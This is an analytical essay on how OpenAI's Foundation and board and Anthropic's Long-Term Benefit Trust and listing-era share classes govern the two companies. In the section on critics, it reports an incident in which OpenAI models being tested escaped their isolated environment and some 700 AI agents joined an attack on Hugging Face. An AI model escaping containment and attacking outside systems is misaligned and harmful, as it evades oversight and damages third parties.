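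| Board | All directors | Nonemployee directors | Votes to dismiss under the 2025 rule | Votes that block | Simple majority of all directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Before July 2026 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Since July 2026 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 5 |

The rule would not have prevented Altman's dismissal in 2023. The three nonemployee directors then were D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. All three voted to dismiss him, and two votes would have been enough under the rule. In 2023 they also needed Sutskever's support, but the rule would have given him no say because he was an employee.

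Shopifreaks presents the two-thirds rule as a way of making Altman harder to dismiss. On the present board it does, but only by one vote. The rule raises the threshold from a simple majority but also takes away the chief executive's own vote, and on a small board these two effects roughly cancel out. If the chief executive is the only employee on the board, everyone attends and the chief executive votes against dismissal, a board with six outside directors needs four votes for dismissal under either rule. With eight outside directors, dismissal takes five votes under a simple majority of the whole board and six under the new rule. Eight is the smallest number of outside directors at which the new rule makes dismissal harder. The board reached that number when it added two directors in July 2026, though this may well be a coincidence.

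The more important change may be that the company's board, where the chair of the SSC has no vote, now chooses and evaluates OpenAI's chief executive. Schizer told the jury that this task was a particularly important responsibility of a nonprofit's board, Piedmont Exedra reported.

### How the Foundation could get round the threshold

The Foundation can still bring about a dismissal indirectly, by changing who sits on the company's board. OpenAI states that the Foundation "can replace directors at any time". The Foundation's eleven directors are the nine on the company's board, plus Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. If all eleven attend, six votes are enough to replace a company director, unless the Foundation's bylaws set a higher threshold.

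Suppose that Kolter, Christiano and four of the eight nonemployee directors on the company's board want to dismiss the chief executive. Dismissal needs two thirds of the nonemployee directors, which means six votes, so the four are two short. But the group has six of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board, enough to remove two of the company directors who disagree. The four are then exactly two thirds of the six remaining nonemployee directors. If the bylaws count empty seats, the Foundation can fill both with people who share the group's view, and the dismissal passes by six votes to two.

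The two-thirds rule therefore protects a chief executive only while most of the Foundation's directors are willing to respect it. Dismissing the chief executive directly requires six of the eight outside directors on the company's board. Doing so through the Foundation requires only four of those eight, if Kolter and Christiano also agree.

Altman's supporters would probably hear of such a plan in advance if the Foundation called a meeting. But if the bylaws OpenAI filed with California in 2017 still apply, six directors could act without a meeting, as the four directors could in 2023. They would first sign a document removing the other five from the Foundation's board, then carry out the rest of the plan in writing the same day.

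A court might ask whether the Foundation had used a smaller vote to avoid a requirement for a larger one, as Air Products tried to do at Airgas. That argument looks weaker here because the Foundation would be using an express power to remove directors. Another employee revolt would be a harder problem, since none of the 2025 documents changes what happens if most of the staff threaten to leave.

### What the Safety and Security Committee can do

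The Foundation can stop a model without dismissing anyone, by acting through the Safety and Security Committee. When the committee began in May 2024, Taylor chaired it, Altman was a member, and its job was to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). On September 15, 2024, the nonprofit's directors unanimously signed a document giving the committee wider authority.

OpenAI has not published that document, but the memorandum confirms the committee's main powers. The committee oversees and reviews how OpenAI and the companies it controls handle safety and security when they develop and deploy models. It can require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. This matters because the thresholds depend on tests, and the committee may have reason to worry about a risk the tests did not measure.

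The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, not the company's. Because the Foundation is a shareholder, its committee does not have the authority of the company's board by default, so the Foundation and the company had to create that authority by contract. Under the memorandum, the contract must give the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, consistent with earlier practice. California's attorney general receives the contract and any material amendments, but the public has not seen it.

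Because the committee belongs to the Foundation, the company's board cannot abolish it or replace its members. The Foundation's board presumably can, and nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The Foundation must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't specify how many days. Replacing a cautious member with a more compliant one might not count as such a change.

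On safety and security issues, the company's charter also requires directors to consider only the mission, rather than balance it against other interests as directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must. A director can therefore vote to delay a model without worrying that the delay will cost shareholders money, and cannot lawfully give weight to revenue when voting to release one.

This duty is much stronger than the usual balancing test, but it has two weak points. The first is its scope. A decision to release a model that could help someone build a weapon is plainly a safety decision, but it is less clear whether a decision to spend computing power on a product instead of safety research is one. In 2025, Not For Private Gain criticized the duty for not explicitly covering lobbying. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security".

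The other weak point is proving a director's motives. A director could sincerely argue that OpenAI serves its mission by staying ahead of less careful rivals, but someone who really wanted the revenue could make the same argument. An attorney general would find it hard to tell the two apart unless the directors recorded their reasons at the time. Not For Private Gain has asked the attorneys general to require such records for important decisions, including releases.

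### Nine people on both boards

OpenAI says the Foundation and the company share directors to make the mission and commercial success "advance together" and to "avoid fragmented governance". This reasoning has some merit. In 2023 the outside directors depended on Altman for information and did not trust what he told them. A separate Foundation board that met a few times a year might know even less about the company. Directors who sit on both boards see the company's plans and finances directly, so they cannot claim ignorance when they act for the Foundation.

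The drawback of sharing directors with the company is that the Foundation's directors mostly supervise themselves. If the company's board makes a reckless decision, nine of the eleven Foundation directors who must judge it will have taken part in it. The memorandum requires them to attend annual training on their separate duties to the two organisations. This may remind them which organisation they are acting for, but it does not provide an independent view of the decision. Not For Private Gain argues that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the company, their power over its board would be effectively meaningless as a protection for the mission. That power would chiefly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

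Kolter and Christiano are the exceptions. Kolter directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and works mainly on AI safety and robustness, according to OpenAI. He can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees but can't vote. He receives all the information that the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given on safety and security. The memorandum bars the SSC's chair from sitting on the company's board.

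From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to the SSC, and made him a non-voting observer at the company. He remains a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

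Christiano is an unlikely choice for anyone who wanted a compliant committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they could verify.

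Christiano was appointed about seven weeks before OpenAI's deadline for having a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board, which it had promised within a year of the recapitalization. Whether his appointment fulfills that promise depends slightly on the document. Delaware required the Foundation to have at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, who do not sit on the company's board, and Kolter and Christiano meet that condition. California's memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides the chair. If "current" means someone already on the board in October 2025, Christiano does not qualify. OpenAI's website also described a second director who would "transition" to the Foundation's board alone, which suggests that OpenAI originally planned to move an existing director.

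On balance, OpenAI seems to have kept the promise in substance. The promise was meant to provide a second director with no seat on the company's board, and even Not For Private Gain had urged OpenAI in 2025 to appoint someone new with relevant expertise. But under the literal reading, an existing director would have left the company's board, reducing the number of people who sit on both boards from nine to eight, while adding Christiano left it at nine.

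In July 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Vélez and Vince to both its own board and the company's, citing their experience of leading global institutions through technological change. Vélez founded and runs the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Vince is chairman and chief executive of BNY, a large American financial company. Their appointments raised the share of the Foundation's directors who sit on both boards from seven of nine (78%) to nine of eleven (82%).

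Directors who serve only on the Foundation's board make it easier for the Foundation to act against the company's management. If the Foundation's board consisted of the same nine people as the company's, removing a company director would take five votes. If Altman opposed the removal, all five would have to come from the eight outside directors. Kolter and Christiano serve only on the Foundation's board, and if both vote for removal, only four of those eight need to join them. With two more Foundation-only directors voting the same way, three would be enough.

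### The critics' case

In September 2026, shortly before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain (2026) published a detailed review of how OpenAI had used its new structure. Its main complaint was that the Foundation had strong formal powers but might lack the people and information to use them. The SSC consists of part-time directors. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March, mostly to give away money, and had no chief executive. The review found no public evidence that anyone worked full time on overseeing the company.

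Taylor's testimony in the Musk trial supports part of this. He described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that did AI research and "ensures safety". Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that the Foundation was only nominally in charge, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The jury rejected Musk's claims as filed too late, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so it never ruled on this point.

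The review's most serious example is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment, and around 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. Its staff had linked suspicious activity to the test in June but had advised that it did not need to be stopped. Not For Private Gain asks whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation.

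The incident shows that something went badly wrong with safety at the company, but it is weaker evidence about the committee, because the public record does not establish whether the SSC knew. If nobody told the SSC, the failure was mainly one of informing its members, and Kolter's right to the company's information did not prevent it. If the SSC knew and did nothing, that would damage the case for the new structure far more.

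The committee also appears to use its powers. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested delays to models, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that it had met no pushback. He has an obvious interest in presenting his committee as effective, but he was under oath, and the lack of pushback suggests that the company accepted its authority. He gave few details of when or why the committee acted, so it is impossible to say whether the delays prevented any harm or cost the company much.

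Not For Private Gain also questions the directors' independence. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. Altman is the only manager on the board, so OpenAI meets the requirement if independence only means not being a manager. The review argues that most of the directors nevertheless have business ties that could affect their judgment when profit and the mission conflict. For example, OpenAI's website features Vélez's and Vince's companies as customers. Directors with such ties still count as nonemployees when the board votes on the chief executive, and any three of them can block a dismissal.

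The Foundation has its own financial interest in the company. By September 2026 its stake was worth close to $200 billion. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could bias the SSC towards speed. The concern is reasonable, although a serious accident could destroy much of the value of the Foundation's existing shares.

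The review's findings are milder than its tone. It lists as potentially broken the duty to consider only the mission on safety, the company's promise to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and the requirement for independent directors. It finds or presumes that OpenAI has complied with most of the other commitments, including the Class N rights and the SSC's power to halt a release. In several places, the critics mainly object that outsiders can't check compliance, because the contract that gives the SSC its approval right, the 2024 document that defines its authority and the agreement on staff and resources are all private.

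### What a stock market listing could change

OpenAI is reportedly preparing to go public in 2027 or sooner. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked the appointments of Vélez and Vince to that plan. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain knew of no amendment to the company's charter since the recapitalization, so the larger board is the main governance change that appears connected to a listing.

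A stock market listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. New shareholders could not vote for directors without the Foundation's written approval, and the Foundation would have to notify California's attorney general before agreeing to give up its sole right to appoint them. Because the Foundation elects the whole board, OpenAI would probably count as a controlled company, but the memorandum would still require a majority of independent directors.

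Selling new shares in a listing would dilute the Foundation's ordinary stake unless it bought some of them, making it harder for the Foundation to stop other shareholders from removing a director. Underwriters or large investors might also ask OpenAI to simplify its structure before they bought shares. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on the mission that the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights will survive a listing.

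Bracy also wants the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, to examine the arrangement. The commission's job is to protect investors, so it may care more about whether buyers understand how few votes they are getting than about whether the Foundation uses its votes well. But its disclosure rules could help people who care about safety. A company that lists in the United States must file its charter, bylaws and material contracts, and those contracts may include the one that lets the SSC stop a release.

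## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before the stock market listing

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI's company, but most of the Foundation's own directors also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects only a majority of Anthropic's board, and none of its known trustees has also been a director.

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI, and they planned a body like the trust from the beginning. An early version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in the documents for the company's Series A funding round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic used the time to rework the legal design and look for members. When the Series C round closed in 2023, the company amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds.

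Anthropic argued that the trust would help protect the general public, which might suffer much of the harm from an AI disaster but can't bargain with the company as customers, employees and suppliers can. Public benefit corporation status lets directors weigh that harm, but by default they answer only to shareholders. The trust would be a different kind of shareholder, and most directors would answer to it as well as to investors. Anthropic expected the trustees to leave everyday business alone and concentrate on extreme risks, for example by making sure that executives had incentives to test future models for catastrophic dangers instead of rushing to release them before competitors.

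### A trust without beneficiaries

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust", a form allowed by Delaware law in which the trustees serve a stated purpose. It has no beneficiaries, who in an ordinary trust can go to court if the trustees misuse the property they manage for them. The trust's purpose matches Anthropic's own. According to Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. Morley is a law professor at Yale, and Berger and Simmerman are partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini. All three helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, so they know it well but are not neutral.

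The trust has no beneficiaries who could sue to hold the trustees to its purpose, so the trust agreement gives the right to enforce that purpose to Anthropic and to groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The known enforcers are therefore the company whose board the trust helps to choose and the investors whose influence it is meant to limit. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, answers to two attorneys general.

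Class T stock has almost no financial value. It carries the right to elect and remove certain directors and to receive advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company or its business.

The Trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors after consulting the directors and the chief executive, whose views they must consider but need not follow. Each trustee serves a one-year term. Morley and colleagues present the short term as a form of accountability, because trustees must regularly judge one another's work. But it makes them accountable only to their fellow trustees, and a trustee who wanted to confront the company could lose the seat within a year if the others disagreed.

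The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, and the company has promised them the results of some of its safety tests. Anthropic may refuse a request in order to protect customers' confidential information, or if the cost would be clearly unreasonable and far greater than the benefit.

Two weeks after Altman's dismissal, an Anthropic spokesperson said the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, even once it had filled three of the five board seats, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. At the time, Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, was telling worried investors and customers that what had happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic, he later told Time. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told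 TheWrap she thought it could happen there.

The formal rules support Hadfield. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, but three of the five directors can, and if a director in a seat the trustees control refuses, the trustees can replace that director. A dismissal would require two groups to agree instead of one, which makes a sudden decision less likely than it was at OpenAI. If the chief executive were dismissed, nothing in the trust's design would stop employees from threatening to leave.

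### How the trust's seats were filled

The trust started with the right to elect one of Anthropic's five directors. It gained a second seat in July 2024 and a third in November 2024. These dates became public in May 2024. The following month, Zach Stein-Perlman, who blogged about AI companies' safety practices at AI Lab Watch, obtained Anthropic's charter from the State of Delaware. His post, Stein-Perlman (2024), *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, and the discussion below it are the main public guide to the rules that applied before the listing.

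Under the charter, the last step, which would give the trust its majority, was due on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever was earlier. The step came in November 2024, which implies that the board made this determination around March 2024. Most of the money Anthropic raised in that period came from Amazon and Google, so their investments brought the trust's majority forward by about two and a half years.

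The trustees were slow to use their rights. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) notes that they were meant to elect a director in the autumn of 2023. Their first choice, Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the data company Confluent, joined only in May 2024. Luke Muehlhauser left the board at the same time to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds AI safety research, so the board still had only four members. The second director the trust is known to have chosen, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, joined a year later, according to *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (Advanced Television, 2025).

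| Date | Change | Directors in office | Seats under the trust's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Kreps joins, Muehlhauser leaves | 4 | 1 of 5 |
| July 2024 | Trust gains a second seat | 4 | 2 of 5 |
| November 2024 | Trust gains a third seat | 4 | 3 of 5 |
| May 2025 | Hastings joins | 5 | 3 of 5 |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell joins | 6 | Not stated |
| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan joins | 7 | A majority |
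| May 2026 | Kreps leaves | 6 | Not stated |

Narasimhan is chief executive of the drug company Novartis. When he joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority. A majority of seven is at least four, but Anthropic had publicly credited the trust with choosing only Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan. The fourth might have been Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and deputy White House chief of staff, though Anthropic (2026) did not state who had appointed him.

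Stein-Perlman thought it was more likely to be Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He understood that common shareholders originally controlled her seat, that the trust took it over in November 2024, and that the trustees never replaced her. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, first assumed it was Liddell but came to agree with Stein-Perlman.

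If they are right, the trust had a majority of seats well before newly chosen outsiders made up a majority of the board. In April 2026 Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan had three of the seven votes. To dismiss Dario Amodei, they would have needed Liddell or Yasmin Razavi, a venture capital investor, unless his sister, Daniela Amodei, voted against him. The trustees could have changed this at any time by replacing her. They may have kept her simply because they were satisfied with her, but her presence meant that the announced majority was weak evidence of how the board would vote in a dispute with management.

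Kreps stepped down on May 22, 2026, which left the trust with three of the six directors, enough to block a decision but not to pass one. The count is the same whether the trust's fourth director was Liddell or Daniela Amodei. Kingston found no timetable for replacing Kreps.

Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to lead AI safety at a US government institute, and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Stein-Perlman considered them the trust's two AI safety experts. Both seats were still empty in late June 2024. The remaining trustees, Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, led organisations working in global health, international development and effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources).

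Richard Fontaine, who had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department, later became a trustee, Anthropic announced. In January 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee as Bahl and Robinson finished their terms, according to Anthropic (2026). After Kreps left the board, Kingston did not list Cuéllar and counted only three trustees: Shah, Fontaine and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

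Kingston wondered whether shareholders had voted to shrink the trust, but two unfilled seats would explain the number of trustees equally well. The trustees' knowledge is a more serious concern. Kingston thought they probably understood foreign policy and economic disruption well but did not have a strong understanding of loss of control over AI, although Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. Trustees without technical expertise can still choose directors who have it, but most of the directors they chose had run large companies.

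### The vote that could undo the trust

The trust's designers wanted some of its details to be changeable. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make changes that would materially alter the trust or its rights. First, the trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. Second, the trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, because the trustees could then have filled the board with people who would approve whatever they proposed. Third, a supermajority of the shareholders could vote for a change without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic calls a "failsafe".

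In 2023 neither Anthropic nor its lawyers published the percentages required for shareholder approval. Stein-Perlman found them in the charter, which set two alternative tests. Both thresholds rose in November 2025, a year after the trust gained its third seat.

| Who must approve | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **First test (all three groups)** | | |
| Founders, by their voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
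| Holders of Series A preferred stock | Majority | 50% |
| Holders of other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |
| **Second test** | | |
| All voting shares except Class T | 75% | 85% |
| **Needed under either test** | | |
| Directors | 75% | 75% |

The first test could be much easier to meet than the second. Suppose that, out of 100 votes, the founders have 30, the Series A investors 10, other voting preferred shareholders 40 and everyone else 20. Before November 2025, 16 founders' votes, 6 Series A votes and 21 other preferred votes would have met the first test, a total of 43, although Delaware's default majority for charter amendments would raise the real minimum to 51. From November 2025, the three groups would need 23, 5 and 30 votes, or 58 in total. The second test would require 75 votes before November 2025 and 85 from then on.

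Anthropic had said that changes without the trustees' consent would need "sufficiently large supermajorities" of shareholders. Stein-Perlman reasonably thought this was misleading, because simple majorities of three groups would be enough. These low thresholds also remained in place for a year after the trust gained its full powers.

However, the first test gave the founders and the early investors a veto each. The 2021 investors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on the dangers of AI. Other shareholders could have bypassed both groups only by meeting the second test, which any group with more than 25% of the votes, or more than 15% from November 2025, could have blocked. If the founders together held more than 15%, nobody could have met either test against their united opposition. The tests were therefore least likely to protect the trustees in a dispute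 where the founders sided with investors.

Israel said in May 2024 that Amazon and Google had no voting shares, and that buyers of Series B stock, much of which had first gone to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had no votes either. Amazon and Google therefore could not combine to abolish the trust, but this also left the decision to fewer people. If 40% of a company's stock carries no votes, holders of 85% of the votes may own only 51% of the stock.

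#### What the directors could block

The directors' vote gave the trust a stronger defence. A change to the Class T provisions needed the support of 75% of the directors, which meant four votes on a board of five, so any two directors could block it. Three trust-elected directors could therefore stop a change even if one of them voted for it, however many shareholders supported it. Two directors could still block a change on a larger board, since it would need five votes on a board of six and six on a board of seven.

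The trust therefore had this protection on paper from its second seat, in July 2024, before it had a majority. But Kreps was the only new director it had elected until Hastings arrived in May 2025. If the charter counted only directors in office, three of the four could have approved a change without Kreps. The trustees might still have had time to respond by filling an empty seat, because the company had to warn them of certain major actions. From July 2024, for example, Anthropic had to give the trust five days to intervene before it sold or transferred stock carrying at least half the total votes. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a threshold of 2%, though he did not know how much that would burden the company.

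The 75% rule also limited the trustees. If they wanted to change the Class T provisions, for example to strengthen the arrangement by making shareholder override harder, two directors elected by other shareholders could block the change.

Another provision seemed to Stein-Perlman to forbid Anthropic from weakening the trust's rights while Class T stock existed, and only the trust could decide to convert that stock into something else. Read literally, these terms would leave the shareholders' failsafe with little effect, and he suspected that he had misunderstood them. Delaware's default rule, which gives a class of stock a vote on charter amendments that would weaken its rights, also suggests that the failsafe would have little effect. Perhaps the failsafe was meant to work mainly through the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

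### The dispute over whether the trust was powerless

Anthropic defended the failsafe as a way to correct mistakes. It called the trust an experiment whose design it was not yet ready to recommend to others, and argued that people rarely get something like this right on the first try. The thresholds would rise as the company gained experience and its technology became more dangerous. Morley and colleagues added that the failsafe protected shareholders against the trustees. Fried and Reiter also favour giving shareholders a "kill switch" over people with this kind of power.

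These two justifications differ in how long the rule is needed. A company that only wanted to repair a faulty design could let the rule expire once the design was shown to work, but investors need protection for as long as the trustees can cost them money. The charter raised the thresholds but never removed the failsafe.

In May 2024, before he had seen the charter, Stein-Perlman argued that public information was consistent with a trust that would lose its powers as soon as it did anything shareholders disliked. Shareholders might never need to vote, because trustees who knew they could be overruled might avoid a confrontation. He worried that a few large investors could assemble a supermajority, and he did not know what it meant for shareholders to "enforce" the trust. He also suspected from Anthropic's silence that the details might be embarrassing, since publishing the trust agreement,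 or at least the supermajority percentages, would otherwise do the company little harm.

One reader suggested the opposite reason for the secrecy, that Anthropic might have feared the trust would look too strong and that customers and investors would see a risk of another crisis like OpenAI's. This is plausible because many people asked Israel about that risk, but major investors would presumably have known the terms already. Both explanations are guesses about motives.

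Another reader thought "powerless" was a huge overstatement. The reader argued that the word would fit only if investors could easily stop the trust from overriding their financial interests, for example by simple majority, and put the chance of that below 5%. Shareholders and politics might limit the trustees' powers, the reader said, but a US president is not powerless just because Congress can sometimes override a veto. Stein-Perlman replied that investors might still "hold an axe over the Trust". Others compared the trust to the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman.

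This disagreement is partly about the meaning of a word, but it is also about whether the trustees could win the most important kind of dispute, such as one over a long pause in releasing models. A sceptic in the discussion argued that Amazon and Google would never have invested billions in a company whose trustees could make their stakes worthless. That inference is weak, because investors often accept some chance of losing everything, and these two may have thought a long pause unlikely.

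#### What Stein-Perlman changed his mind about

The charter answered some of the criticism. Stein-Perlman called the absence of anything obviously bad "a small positive update", but warned that he lacked the legal background to spot a well-hidden loophole. He first described the thresholds before November 2025 as "pretty low", then tentatively concluded that they were very reasonable after trying to work out who held which shares. However, he could not tell from public information who held the votes. For example, some Series C shares carried votes and others did not, and he did not know which investors had which.

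He also withdrew much of his objection to the enforcement clause. Someone independent of Anthropic told him that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the trust's rules. He had not verified this and remained somewhat suspicious. A reader had similarly said in the earlier discussion that a purpose trust needs someone to enforce it, though it was unclear whether enforcement included a power to dissolve the trust.

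This explanation is probably right, but the trustees' duties include responsibly balancing the mission with shareholders' financial interests. If they replaced directors to force a long and expensive pause, shareholders could claim that the trustees had ignored those interests and so had broken the rules. A court might well reject the claim, especially if the trustees had documented a serious danger, but the threat of a lawsuit could make them hesitate.

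#### What the charter left unknown

The most important gap concerned changes to the trust agreement. If shareholders could amend it by supermajority without the 75% vote of directors, they could give themselves the power to choose the trustees, and the new trustees could then use the Class T votes to replace the trust's directors. None of this would require amending the charter, so the directors' power to block a charter amendment would not prevent it.

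Morley and colleagues wrote that the charter, the trust agreement and related contracts all used "a single, harmonized set of processes" for amendments. That might mean the directors' vote applied to the trust agreement too, but their description of the failsafe mentions only a supermajority of shareholders, so this remained unclear. Stein-Perlman asked Anthropic to publish the agreement or let a trusted outsider read it in confidence and report any serious concerns. He also wanted the company to commit to promptly announcing major changes to the trust.

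One reader of the charter noticed that the voting agreement, a contract among shareholders, might be able to cover Class T shares, and asked whether it let anyone direct how the trust voted. If it did, the trustees could have been much less independent than they appeared from the charter. There is no public evidence that it did.

Anthropic also changed its mission before the trust had any directors on the board. The 2021 charter committed the company to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison (2026) found, in copies that Stein-Perlman had shared, that later versions replaced this with humanity's long-term benefit. The newer wording suits a company worried about catastrophic risk.

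Until Anthropic filed to go public in 2026, outsiders also could not tell how close the founders and investors were to the thresholds. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the filing described a new arrangement in which the trust would control a majority of board seats and the founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on certain other matters.

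## Anthropic as a listed company: the trust, the founders and the public shareholders

Anthropic became a listed company on November 19, 2026, after publishing its prospectus in late October. The trust kept its power to choose most of the directors, but the founders received a new share that gives them a fixed majority in any ordinary shareholder vote, and they cast their votes as a block.

Anthropic added the founder share late. The company has published seven drafts of the prospectus, and the first gave special control only to the trust, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's newsletter. By late September it was asking existing shareholders to approve the addition, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026).

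Under Delaware law, the board also had to propose the new charter. One of the seven seats was empty in September, and three of the six remaining directors appear to have held the trust's seats. If all six voted, the founder share needed a vote from at least one of those three. Daniela Amodei, herself a founder, may have been one of them, which weakens this as evidence that the trust approved.

### Five classes of common stock

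The table follows two accounts of the prospectus, one by NDTV Profit and the other, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who writes a newsletter about AI. Shares without economic rights give their holder no claim on the company's profits or on the money from a sale.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share; 49.9% of the total on general matters | Yes |
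| E | Employees other than the seven founders | Only on certain special matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the board; generally no other vote | No |

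"General matters" include elections for the seats that the trust does not control. Anthropic's Class N shares let Amazon and Google own part of the company without voting, unlike OpenAI's Class N shares, which carry the power to appoint the whole board.

A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share, which carries a vote, when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Such sales do not reduce the founders' voting power, because the Class F share keeps 50.1% of the votes however many Class A shares exist. If the number of Class A shares doubled, each one's share of the total vote would halve.

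Class E is the least familiar of the five classes. An employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi, and the class disappears when the Class F share does.

### What the founders can do with 50.1%

Founder LLC has seven members: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder who remains a member has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority decides. Four people can therefore direct 50.1% of the votes even if the other three founders and every public shareholder disagree. To form a majority, the Amodeis need two other founders to vote with them. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member.

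With 50.1% of the vote, the founders can win every election for the three board seats outside the trust's control, and they can normally remove those three directors too. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock that they cannot change the outcome of a shareholder vote or a director election "regardless of how they vote".

If a decision needed two thirds of this voting power, the Class F share would fall 16.6 percentage points short. The founders would then need about a third of the Class A votes, which make up 49.9 points in all.

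The founders already own much of that third. After the offering, each founder held about 3.2% of the Class A stock, which carried 1.6% of Anthropic's total votes, according to Financial Express. Seven founders voting together therefore have about 61.3% of the total (50.1% from the Class F share and 11.2% from their Class A stock). To reach two thirds, they would need only about 14% of the Class A shares held by others. Other shareholders could not pass anything at either threshold without the Class F share, because all the Class A shares together carry less than half the votes.

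The calculation assumes that the rule requires two thirds of all outstanding votes. If the rule counted only votes cast, and the holders of half the Class A shares did not vote, the Class F shares alone would make up 66.8% of the votes cast.

The founders lose their advantage when they cannot agree. The Class F share then votes in the same proportions as everyone else's shares, as Legal 500 explains. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. If 55% of the Class A votes favor the proposal, 55% of the Class F votes do too, and it passes. Class A holders would decide the matter, although the founders' own shares make up about 22% of that class.

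The table shows how the main powers are divided, assuming the trust has filled all four of its seats, directors side with whoever elected them, and Delaware's default majorities apply.

| Decision | The trust | Founders who control the Class F share | Other Class A shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the four Class T seats | Decides | No vote | No vote |
| Fill the other three seats | No vote | Decide | Cannot change the result |
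| Dismiss the chief executive | Its four directors can decide | Their three directors cannot block | No vote |
| Amend the charter | Its four directors can block | Can block | Cannot block |

### The trust's four seats

The trust appoints and removes four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). But it cannot itself dismiss the chief executive.

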